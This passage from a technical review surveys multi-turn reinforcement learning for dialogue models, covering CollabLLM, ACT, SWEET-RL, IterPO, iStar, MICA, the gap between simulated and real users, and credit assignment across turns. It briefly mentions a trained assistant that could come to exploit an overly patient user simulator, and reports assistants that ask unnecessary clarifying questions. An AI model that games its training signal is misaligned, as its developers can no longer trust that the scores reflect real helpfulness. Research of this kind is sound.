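A separate comparison on the article task isolates the effect of looking ahead. Three versions used immediate rewards: a judge's rating of the reply's helpfulness, the task score alone, and the full score with $w = 0$. Versions with $w$ of 1, 2 or 3 did better than these three on article match, length and interactivity. Wu and colleagues recommend $w = 2$ as a balance between quality and computation.

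In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the code at once and makes several assumptions, such as that the user wants common words removed. The other reply asks what the user needs. The helpfulness judge preferred the first reply, while the task score alone gave both zero, because the first was wrong and the second contained no code. With a window of two or three turns, the question scored far higher than the immediate code.

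The trained model also asks unnecessary clarifying questions. On a question-answering test it had not been trained for, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted model or the trained one. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6%, cut the time spent by 10.4%, and increased the share of people who rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10 from 39% to 57%. Some participants complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. The results support the training method as a whole, but the study included no assistant trained on immediate rewards,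 so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from rewarding replies for their effect on later turns.

### The label and the loss are separate choices

Two of the CollabLLM versions used the ordinary DPO loss on pairs of single replies to one history. This setup fails when raters see only the next reply, but here it beat both untrained baselines on every task because the simulation ranked replies by the conversations that followed them. Zhang and colleagues' clarifying-question experiment also kept the loss and changed the labels in the same way. The myopia attributed to DPO therefore comes from the labels developers usually give it.

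The loss still matters in one respect, because a DPO label records which reply won but not by how much. If developers run enough simulations to rank every pair correctly, a reply that succeeds 61% of the time beats one that succeeds 60% of the time in every label, and DPO pushes the two apart as hard as it would if their success rates were 90% and 60%. REFUEL's regression target would be thirty times smaller for the first pair than for the second.

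In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) use DPO with preference labels that only sometimes depend on what follows the reply. Their method, ACT, trains a model to choose between asking a question and answering. It starts with recorded conversations in which each turn is labelled with the right action. The recorded reply is the preferred one in each pair, and a larger model writes the rejected reply by taking the opposite action.

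During training, the model also writes its own reply. If a classifier finds that this reply takes the wrong action, the reply becomes the rejected item. If the action is right, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The simulated conversation becomes the preferred item if the answer is good enough and the rejected item if not.

The table shows results on questions about financial reports, after training on 50 conversations. The first score measures whether the model asks and answers at the right times, giving both actions equal weight. The second measures the final answers in conversations where the model asked a question.

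| Training | Choice of action | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO on replies from a stronger and a weaker model | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| ACT's starting pairs only | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT with the model's own replies, no simulation | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Simulation raised the score for answers after a question by seven points and the score for choice of action by less than one. Each version asks in somewhat different cases, so the second column does not compare the same cases. The pattern still fits the method, because the recorded labels determine when to ask and the simulation only measures how well the conversation then goes. In the login records, four in five openings would be labelled "answer", and ACT would reject a question in those conversations without simulating what followed. Chen and colleagues list their reliance on the recorded labels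 as the main limitation.

### How simulated users differ from people

REFUEL, CollabLLM and ACT all use a simulated user's reactions as evidence of how real users would react. The simulator is usually a chat model told to play a user, and chat models have learned to be helpful and clear.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They also had 31 simulators play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give names and order numbers at the start and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with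 people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

Simulated customers who are more patient than real ones can change which reply looks better, because they can inflate the success rate of some replies more than others. An equal rise for every reply would do no harm. Suppose simulated customers who receive the wrong login instructions stay in the chat, whereas real ones give up, and the model then asks its question. In simulation, opening with the instructions succeeds in $0.6 + 0.4\times0.9 = 96\%$ of cases, while opening with the question succeeds in 90%. An exact REFUEL update with $\eta = 10$ would reduce how often the model opens with the question from 20% to 12%, and success with real customers would drop from 66% to 64%.

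Other comparisons find the same gap in other settings. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, grouped users by how they make requests, give context and respond, then measured how differently real and simulated users fall into the groups. For coding, two sets of real users were 0.03 apart, while real users and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest of 24 simulators, were 0.25 apart. For writing, the figures were 0.02 and 0.47. Larger models were not reliably closer to real users, but a mix of two simulators with different habits was closer than either alone. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which covers 16 kinds of chatbot use, adds that simulators miss some domain-specific behaviour.

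Better prompts have had only limited success in making simulated users resemble real ones. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated searchers averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. Telling the model to be brief and showing it real messages changed such averages, but a classifier still scored at least 0.85 at distinguishing simulated sessions from real ones, where guessing scores 0.5. A prompt that Zhou and colleagues based on their own findings brought some of the simulated users' habits closer to people's but made the overall match worse.

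The final score can mislead too. τ-bench automatically checks whether the database ends in the expected state. People rated 71% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. A training method that relied on such a check would optimize for the wrong outcomes even if its simulation of the customer were perfect.

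### Does a better simulator train a better assistant?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same reinforcement-learning method and changed only the user simulator. One simulator was a model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had written in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the main test, 283 people wrote a document with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

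Training against the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that partner from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. In tests with people, it won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-playing model. In a separate benchmark, increasing model size gave a clear improvement for the fine-tuned simulator but not for the role-playing model.

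This is the best evidence that realism matters for training, though it comes from writing tasks and a small assistant model. Participants also judged single replies, so they may have passed over questions that would have improved the finished document.

Role-playing simulators can be useful. CollabLLM trained with one, and people rated the result highly, though CollabLLM's reward explicitly favoured engagement and brevity, which may have made the simulator's faults matter less. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant also improved on its untrained version when trained with each of three simulators, one of them an ordinary chat model.

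In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter user simulator on human conversations and on people's own reports of what they were thinking as they wrote. They also rewarded it for 13 awkward habits, such as changing requirements midway or failing to answer a clarifying question. Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The MIMESIS-trained agents also did better with all nine simulators that neither group had been trained with. No people took part in that test, so it shows only that the agents cope with unfamiliar simulators, not that they cope with customers.

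Phan and colleagues also report that an agent's success rate on τ-bench rises to 82–84% when recent frontier models play the customer, compared with 63.6% when people do. But Zhou and colleagues reported the same 63.6% with people using an older agent, so part of this wider gap may come from a difference in agents.

### DIAL

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, apply the shared-history comparison to the simulator itself. Their simulator plays users of a mental-health support chatbot, who may be resistant or distressed. They first fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on up to 160,000 real sessions. The simulated users then behave more like real ones but start to repeat common phrases.

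A second model, the discriminator, then learns to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and updates its estimate after every user message. If $p_t$ is its probability that the session is real after message $t$, the message's reward is the change in log-odds:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

A message that lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.2, for example, has a reward of −1.39. For each of the two worst messages in a session, the simulator writes eight alternatives given the same history, and the best becomes the preferred message in a DPO pair. The researchers keep a pair only if the preferred message has a positive reward and the rejected one a negative reward. They then train a new discriminator on the improved simulator and repeat the process.

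When members of the research team compared a real session with a simulated one, they picked the real one 55% of the time after three rounds of DIAL, down from 67% before DIAL. The more useful test is whether simulated sessions expose the same faults in a chatbot as real ones. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation between fault rates in simulated and real sessions was 0.53 after fine-tuning alone, rose to 0.82 after two rounds of DIAL, and fell to 0.78 after the third. The mix of faults in simulated sessions was closest to the mix in real sessions in the third round.

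A simulator that ranks whole chatbots correctly may still misjudge which of two replies to the same message is better, and training depends on that judgment. Zhu and colleagues have not yet used DIAL to train an assistant.

### The cost of rollouts

Continuing every conversation to its end takes much more compute as conversations get longer. To compare two replies at each turn of a ten-turn conversation, with one rollout per reply, the model has to write 110 replies. For 20 turns it has to write 420, because there are more comparisons and the rollouts are longer. The simulator adds nearly as many messages, and averaging over several rollouts multiplies the total.

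If CollabLLM's window extends two turns ahead, it reduces the number of replies needed to 54 for ten turns and 114 for 20, but nothing beyond the window affects the score. REFUEL instead makes one comparison per conversation, at a random turn. For ten turns, this takes about 16 replies on average and introduces no bias, but it yields a single noisy pair. Another option is to train a critic to predict how a conversation will end, so that fewer conversations have to be run to the end.

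### Estimates that go stale

Labels from rollouts go out of date as training changes the policy that continues the conversations. If a model doesn't use the answer to its login question at first, its rollouts correctly show no benefit from asking. Those labels become wrong once the model learns to use the answer.

Fresh rollouts solve this, but they require running the simulation again. The measured benefit has been small so far. REFUEL's average win rate rose from 56.3% after one round to 56.6% after two. In CollabLLM, further DPO training on new pairs raised the task scores by 0.4 to 1 point. Conversations in REFUEL's experiments had at most five turns, so the model had little room to develop strategies that would make the first round's estimates outdated.

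The simulator can go out of date in the same way, since, as Suh and colleagues point out, it has to stay realistic as the assistant changes. Their fine-tuned simulator learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. If training produced an assistant that asked three questions in a row, that data would contain few examples of how people react. The simulator might then be more patient than real users, and the assistant could come to exploit this. They suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant improves, or running short rollouts that branch from real conversations to keep the simulated messages close to human ones.

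Their own assistant passed one test of this kind. It scored 82.8 with a simulator built from later conversations with other chatbots, compared with 76.8 for the best assistant trained with role-play.

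## Estimating the contribution of each turn

Developers can score a reply without running a rollout by using a critic to predict how the conversation will end. This prediction is hard early in a conversation, and a poor critic assigns credit to the wrong replies. Some recent methods make the prediction easier, and others don't use a critic.

### A critic that reads the reference solution

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic the right answer, which the dialogue model never sees. Its benchmark, ColBench, requires a model to find out what a user wants. In the programming task, the model receives a short description of a Python function and has to ask for the missing details. A simulated user who has the finished code answers each question briefly in words. The model has ten rounds, and it scores 1 if its function passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. In the design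 task, the model writes a web page and the simulated user describes how it differs from a reference page. CLIP, an image model, is used to measure the similarity between the two pages, which is the final score.

In the programming task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with no further training solved 6.9% of the problems when it had to answer at once and 22.4% when it could ask the user questions first.

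SWEET-RL trains in two stages. The first uses pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one of which scored higher than the other. The critic is itself a language model, and its score for a reply of $L$ tokens is

$$A_\theta(s_t,a_t,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t,a_t^{1:l-1},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t,a_t^{1:l-1},c)},$$

where $a_t^l$ is the $l$-th token of the reply and $c$ is the reference solution. This is the average log-ratio per token between the trained critic and its frozen starting version. The training loss adds up the scores of all the turns in each conversation and applies the Bradley–Terry model to the two totals.

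In the second stage, the dialogue model generates 16 candidate replies to each recorded history, and the critic ranks them. One reply from the top half and one from the bottom half form a preference pair for standard DPO. This stage needs neither the simulated user nor any new conversations.

The table compares SWEET-RL, SFT on successful conversations, and DPO on whole conversations. All three started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how often each model's page was closer to the reference than GPT-4o's.

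| Model | Programming tasks solved | Design win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| SFT on successes | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| Whole-conversation DPO | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 40.4% | 50.0% |

The six-point lead over DPO in programming is larger than chance would usually produce with 1,000 test problems. The design result comes from 500 tasks and is less certain.

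The lead comes from giving the critic the reference solution. When Zhou and colleagues withheld it, the trained model solved 31.2% of the programming problems, no better than with whole-conversation DPO. The form of the score also mattered. When the critic used a separate numerical output instead of the log-ratios, the trained model solved 36.2%. Without the division by $L$, it wrote shorter and shorter replies and solved only 3.6%.

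The critic also needs enough data. SWEET-RL did worse than DPO with 3,000 recorded conversations and did better only with more. The full programming set had 15,000 conversations.

### Why labels for whole conversations can train turn scores

The critic's labels compare whole conversations, and many ways of dividing credit among the turns fit the same label. It is therefore surprising that the critic's scores for single turns are useful at all.

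Zhou and colleagues offer part of the answer in a short proof. If the user's response is fully predictable from the history, the reply and the reference solution, luck plays no part and the true advantages add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}A^\pi(s_t,a_t,c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t - V^\pi(s_1,c).$$

The published proof omits the starting value $V^\pi(s_1,c)$, but the omission doesn't affect the result because this value cancels between two conversations about the same task. The true advantages therefore explain the labels just as well as the final scores do, and a critic that learned them would fit the data perfectly.

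The right division of credit is therefore one possible solution, but training may not find it. Fitting a single critic to thousands of conversations narrows the choice. Greetings appear in winning and losing conversations alike, so giving them a high score would not help to distinguish the two. A question about a case that the reference code handles should appear more often in winning conversations, and a critic with access to the code can recognise such a question even in a new task.

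The reference solution also makes the predictability assumption more plausible. The simulated user answers from the finished code, so a critic with the same code can largely predict answers that would otherwise look random to it.

In the login example, suppose the critic's input includes whether the customer forgot the password or has a locked account, but the support model's input does not. If the model asks its question 20% of the time, the critic would learn these advantages:

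| Cause of the failure | Share of customers | Advantage of asking | Advantage of sending instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten password | 60% | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Locked account | 40% | +0.72 | −0.18 |
| Average | | +0.24 | −0.06 |

The averages match the advantages of a critic that isn't given the cause. Zhou and colleagues prove this in general, so a method that weights each update by the size of the advantage is still correct on average when its critic has extra information.

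Their second stage, however, uses only the ranking. This critic ranks the instructions slightly above the question for the 60% of customers who forgot their password, and the question far above the instructions for the 40% with locked accounts. DPO treats the two margins alike, so the question is preferred in 40% of the comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, DPO would lower the rate of asking from 20% to 14%, even though every ranking is correct for its customer.

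ColBench largely avoids this problem because blind guesses seldom succeed there, as the 6.9% figure shows. In a task with few possible answers, developers would do better to keep the sizes of the critic's scores, as REFUEL's squared loss does with rollout scores.

### A learned Q-value as an ordinary reward

Reference solutions do not exist for most conversations. A company may have only its logs and the outcome of each case. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, show how to use these with the tools that developers already have for single replies. Their method, IterPO, repeats three steps:

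1. The current model talks to users, and the company records the conversations and their outcomes.
2. A reward model learns to predict, from a history and a reply, the return that followed.
3. The dialogue model trains on single replies to the recorded histories, with this prediction as the reward.

The second step estimates the Q-value with a reward model. In the login records, the predictions that minimise the squared error are the two success rates, 0.9 for the question and 0.6 for the instructions. The reward model averages the lucky guesses with the failures, whereas outcome-weighted SFT copies the lucky guesses. The third step is a contextual bandit whose scores include the later turns, and the best reply is the question.

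Training each reply separately is safe because of a classical result, the policy improvement theorem. Suppose that at every history, the new policy $\pi'$ chooses replies with at least as high an average Q-value as the old policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big] = V^\pi(s).$$

Using $\pi'$ for the first reply and $\pi$ for the rest then does at least as well as using $\pi$ throughout. The same inequality applies at the second history, so switching the second reply to $\pi'$ cannot lower the expected return either. Continuing to the last turn gives $V^{\pi'}(s)\ge V^\pi(s)$ for every history. In practice the Q-values are estimates, and the guarantee weakens as their error grows.

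Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model both as the model being trained and as a stand-in for real users. In each of four rounds, the current model held 400 conversations with the stand-in, and training used only the recorded conversations.

The table shows the average discounted return on new scenarios. The single-turn baseline used the same optimiser but treated each turn as a separate problem. KTO trained on turns from the conversations, each labelled by whether the two sides reached a deal.

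| Task | Original model | Single-turn training | KTO | ArCHer | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Dividing items | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Sharing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Project with five issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

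IterPO performed best on five tasks, but on the camping task it did no better than single-turn training and worse than two other methods. Its advantage over single-turn training was largest on tasks where the two sides could trade one issue against another. In the item-dividing and job-offer tasks, the trained model revealed its private values less often and conceded minor points to gain on major ones.

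Looking ahead brought almost no improvement on the sale of a single item. This is the setting of the seller who opens with a high price, but the scoring discourages patience because each turn of delay multiplies the final reward by 0.9. Holding out for two more turns therefore increases the reward only if it raises the price by more than 23%. The discount also rewards quick deals on the other tasks, although the quality of the final deals improved on all six.

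ArCHer, the 2024 method that nests token-level decisions inside turn-level ones, was an early attempt to train a turn-level critic for language models. Its critic learns partly from its own estimates for the following turn, which reduces noise but can make training unstable. IterPO learns from the recorded returns instead. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of ArCHer adapted to recorded data, and found that its original small critic did better on every task than a larger one built on the dialogue model itself.

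IterPO mainly requires a critic that is reliable for the replies it scores. The reward model has little evidence about replies that the recorded model never gave. If the support agent never asks a question, the predicted return for asking is an extrapolation. Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting the model to vary its tone, length and use of emoji during data collection. This would produce more varied wording but not necessarily new strategies, and the records would no longer come from the policy whose values the critic is meant to learn.

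### Step rewards without a reference solution

SWEET-RL trains its critic once, on old conversations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, keep retraining theirs as the dialogue model changes. Their method, iStar, has the current model hold several conversations from the same starting point and pairs the better ones with the worse ones by their final scores. A second model, $\pi_\phi$, learns from these pairs with the whole-conversation DPO loss. The reward for a reply is then

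$$r_\phi(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the dialogue model that produced the conversations. A reply scores well if learning from the outcomes made it more probable.

iStar does not rely on these rewards alone. It normalises them over all the turns in the group, normalises the final scores over the conversations, and adds the two. A reply can therefore lose credit for its own low score in a successful conversation, but the real outcome still counts.

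The step reward resembles an advantage, and iStar treats it as one. Each reply gets its own step reward and no share of later ones, which avoids the incentive Knox and colleagues describe to prolong the conversation.

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on the SOTOPIA role-plays. The table shows GPT-4o's goal ratings, out of 10, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, averaged over three training runs. GRPO here uses only the final scores.

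| Training | Hard scenarios, talking to itself | All scenarios, talking to itself | Hard scenarios, talking to GPT-4o | All scenarios, talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.89 | 6.95 | 5.82 | 7.43 |
| GRPO | 7.92 | 9.12 | 6.68 | 8.14 |
| GRPO with iStar | 8.06 | 9.20 | 7.16 | 8.45 |

The gains on hard scenarios, which the paper describes as 14% and 48%, are 0.14 and 0.48 points on the ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%. The first gain is close to the variation between runs, and the second is well above it. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from GRPO.

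The justification for iStar, like that for whole-conversation DPO, requires the other side's responses to be predictable. A SOTOPIA partner is a language model that can answer in many ways, so the step rewards partly reflect luck.

The preference loss nevertheless seems more useful for training a critic than for training the dialogue model directly. Liu and colleagues found that plain GRPO beat whole-conversation DPO on SOTOPIA, and that iStar improved on GRPO. SWEET-RL also beat DPO, but only when it used the reference solution. A critic can score replies that were in no pair, whereas direct DPO trains only on the replies in its pairs and penalizes even the good ones in losing conversations. iStar also checks its critic against real outcomes in every round.

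iStar needs no reference solution, but something has to rank the finished conversations. In SOTOPIA that was a language model's rating, so the step rewards inherit any preference the judge has for a particular style.

### One score for every turn

GRPO, which Horst and colleagues used on dialogue games, needs no critic at all. Every turn of conversation $i$ receives the same advantage:

$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{R(\tau^{(i)}) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

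where the mean and standard deviation cover the final scores of a group of conversations from the same starting point. Suppose ten login conversations include two that open with the question, both successful, and eight that open with the instructions, of which five succeed. The mean score is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.46. Every reply in a successful conversation gets +0.65, and every reply in a failed one gets −1.53.

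In this group, a lucky guess gets the same advantage as the question. But the instructions have an average advantage of −0.16 over the eight conversations, so the update favours the question. If all ten conversations end the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

GRPO is thus right on average but noisy. *Drowning in Routine* calculates how much of the noise comes from turns that don't matter. A turn is routine if the final score has the same distribution whichever reply the model gives, and critical otherwise. The share of critical turns is the decision density, $\rho$.

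If a conversation gains routine turns while the number of critical turns stays fixed, the expected update stays the same size. But GRPO multiplies the random gradient from each routine turn by the conversation's score, so the variance of the update grows in proportion to the total number of turns $T$, and its standard deviation grows as $\sqrt{T}$. A perfect critic gives routine turns an advantage of exactly zero, so adding them does not increase the noise.

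The ratio between the two signal-to-noise levels therefore satisfies

$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{conversation}}} \propto \rho^{-1/2}.$$

If one turn in 25 matters, the gain from turn-level credit is $\sqrt{25} = 5$ times what it is when every turn matters. Dialogue length by itself does not change the gain, so the result gives little reason to use a critic in a 50-turn negotiation where every offer matters.

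Real critics make errors, which bring back some of the noise from routine turns. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance that these errors add per turn, the gain becomes proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}$. With $\rho = 0.04$, an error variance of 0.04 reduces the factor of 5 to 3.5, and one of 0.25 reduces it to 1.9. So a critic helps most when few turns matter, but small errors also reduce its benefit most then. The formula covers only random errors. A critic that consistently overrates politeness would push the model in the wrong direction however little noise it added.

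The researchers checked the result in an artificial maze of doors, where they could set $\rho$ exactly. Turn-level credit multiplied the signal-to-noise ratio by 17.4 when one turn in 51 was critical and by 2.3 when every turn was. The first gain is about 7.6 times the second, close to the predicted factor of $\sqrt{51} \approx 7.1$. The effect on training was much smaller. GRPO took about twice as many steps as training with turn-level credit to reach the target score at the low density, and the same number when every turn was critical. The step counts also exclude the extra rollouts used for the critic's estimates.

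Even 17.4 is a best case, because few turns in a real conversation are perfectly routine. Routine turns may also add little noise, since a trained model may give almost the same reply every time. The researchers also didn't measure $\rho$ for any language model. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that failures in household tasks often come from a few wrong steps, and gives an example in which nine correct turns precede a wrong tenth. This suggests a low density but doesn't establish it, because a turn where the model could have gone wrong is critical even if it chose correctly.

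### Immediate and later credit in emotional support

If something scores every turn as it happens, developers can assign turn-level credit without a critic. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, do this for emotional support. Their simulated user has three kinds of need, for understanding, for comfort and for encouragement to act, and a judge model estimates how each reply changes them. The needs form a vector $(x,y,z)$ that reaches zero when the user has all the support they wanted. The reward for a reply is the reduction in the distance to zero:

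$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t, \qquad \phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2+y_t^2+z_t^2}.$$

Rewarding the change in distance matters because the distance itself depends mostly on earlier turns. If the reward were the distance, a poor reply near the end of a good conversation would score better than a good reply at the start of a hard one.

This reward is still immediate, so MICA also computes each turn's return $R_t$, the sum of its reward and all later ones, discounted by 0.95 per turn. Two invented conversations show how the reward and the return differ. In A, the model comforts the user straight away. In B, it first asks a question that has no immediate effect, then uses the answer in its second reply.

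| Conversation | Distance at the start and after each reply | Immediate rewards | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4, 2 | 6 and 2 | 7.9 and 2 |
| B | 10, 10, 4 | 0 and 6 | 5.7 and 6 |

By immediate reward, B's question is worthless. Its return of 5.7 gives it most of the credit for the progress that followed.

MICA normalises the two signals differently and gives them equal weight:

$$\hat{A}_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{R_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

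It compares each return only with returns at the same turn number in the group's other conversations, because typical returns change as a conversation goes on. It compares immediate rewards across all turns, because they showed no such trend.

Two conversations can have very different histories at the same turn. A's second reply gets less credit than B's on both measures, partly because A had already met most of the user's needs and had less left to gain. Comparing replies from a shared history would avoid this problem but require many more rollouts.

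Zhang and colleagues compared MICA with two methods that used the same rewards. GRPO summed the rewards and assigned the total to every turn. A version of REINFORCE++ normalised the immediate rewards across the training batch. The table shows scores on EMPA, the benchmark they used to build the training environment.

| Model | Original | GRPO | Immediate rewards | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
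| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

GRPO received the same judgements as MICA, so its lower scores reflect how it used them. On the Qwen2.5 model, immediate rewards account for about three-quarters of MICA's lead over GRPO. On the Qwen3 models, they account for about half or less, so later credit may have helped more there. Results were best when returns had between 50% and 70% of the weight.

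The method depends on a judge that can score every turn. Zhang and colleagues replaced their judge with two other language models, and the EMPA scores of the trained models changed by at most 2.7 points. The three judges gave different amounts of credit but largely agreed on its direction. The gains therefore don't come from the peculiarities of one judge, though they could still come from an error that all three share. MICA's gains were much smaller on two tests of emotional intelligence outside the training environment, at 1.7 points on each test for the largest model.

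### Separate scales for turns and whole conversations

Combining two kinds of reward can give too little influence to the one on the smaller scale. Suppose a sales agent gets small rewards for the wording of each reply, with advantages that vary by about 0.1, and a large reward for a sale, with advantages that vary by about 1. If developers add the two sets of advantages and then normalise the total, the wording has about a tenth of the influence of the sale.

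DuCA, Yang and colleagues' method for sales dialogue, normalises the turn and conversation advantages separately before adding them, so that each has the same influence. The turn rewards come from simple rules. A reply's reward rises as its length approaches 30 tokens, and the reply can be penalised for repetition or copying a standard script. The reward for the whole conversation depends on both the sale and compliance.

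DuCA also uses two critics, one for each kind of reward. At each turn, the advantage for the whole conversation is the final result minus the critic's prediction of it. If a customer has already lost interest, a good critic predicts failure, so the replies that follow receive little penalty. GRPO would penalize them as much as the reply that lost the customer.

The separate scales contributed little to sales. The agent made a sale in 24.4% of test conversations with them and 24.1% without them, compared with 22.9% for GRPO, so most of the lead over GRPO must come from something else. Removing the scales lowered compliance from 66.7 to 64.1 out of 100. It also slightly lowered repetition between turns, from 2.7% to 1.7%, although giving the small rewards their own scale should have helped them control repetition.

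Normalising the final scores and step rewards separately made a bigger difference in iStar's tests on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The success rate was 76.6% with final scores alone, 81.3% with step rewards added to the final scores before normalising, and 89.1% with the two normalised separately. Each figure comes from a single training run. iStar's step rewards estimate each action's contribution to success, whereas DuCA's rules measure only the quality of the wording, so normalising their scores separately, such as the score for length, still doesn't show which reply won the customer.

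### Rewarding a change in belief

When the goal of a conversation is to find something out, a model's own probabilities can supply the turn scores. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained models on the game of twenty questions, in which a player has to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they measured the probability $b_t$ that the model gave to the secret word. The turn's score is

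$$\Delta\text{Belief}_t = \log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}.$$

In the login example, suppose the target is the true cause and the customer always answers correctly. If the account is locked, the answer raises the model's probability for that cause from 0.4 to 1, which gives the question a score of 0.92. If the customer forgot the password, the probability rises from 0.6 to 1, for a score of 0.51. The score is available as soon as the customer answers, without a rollout or a critic.

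But the score measures information, which is different from success. If customers reported whether the reset instructions had worked, a failure would reveal the locked account as clearly as an answer to the question would, and the instructions would earn the same belief reward. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, therefore also gives every turn the final result of the game:

$$r_t = r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\max(\Delta\text{Belief}_t, 0) + r_{\text{penalty}}.$$

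The penalty covers wrong formatting, repeated questions and long games. The method compares $r_t$ with the rewards at the same turn in 16 attempts. Belief rewards from later turns do not count towards earlier turns, so a question that only sets up a better question gets credit for that only through the final result.

In a first check that the signal was useful, models wrote eight possible questions at each turn and asked the one that raised the belief most. Choosing that question requires knowing the secret word. The models won more games this way. In training, small weights worked best, with $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.1.

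The next table shows the share of games won on 433 new words. The middle row is GRPO with one score for the whole game.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| SFT, then ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model that wasn't trained on the game, won 14.4% of games. ΔBelief-RL also reduced repeated questions faster than GRPO did, although both methods penalised long games. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the belief reward from the effect of comparing rewards turn by turn. Auzina and colleagues report that the gains carried over to customer-service and personalisation tasks, and that success rates changed little when larger models answered the questions.

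In theory, ignoring falls in belief has a drawback, because it rewards a model for losing belief and then regaining it. A model whose belief drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and then returns to 0.4 gains 0.69, even though its belief is no higher than before. If falls were counted, the drop and recovery would cancel out, because the scores for a whole game would add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial belief. In the researchers' tests, however, ignoring falls gave the most stable training and the best results.

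ΔBelief-RL needs a target that developers know during training and can put into words. A support company could use the cause an engineer recorded when closing each case. A price negotiation or a conversation with someone in distress may have no single hidden fact to find, in which case turn scores have to come from a judge or from a critic trained on outcomes.

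## Keeping several good paths open with flow-based training

Most of the methods described so far push a model towards whichever reply scores best. If two replies are about equally good, the model can end up using only one of them because of chance events early in training. A company may want to keep both in case one stops working. The login question, for example, stops working if a redesign removes the lock message from the page.

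A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to reach every good result, each with a probability proportional to its reward. One early use was designing molecules, where researchers want many different candidates, not just the best one.

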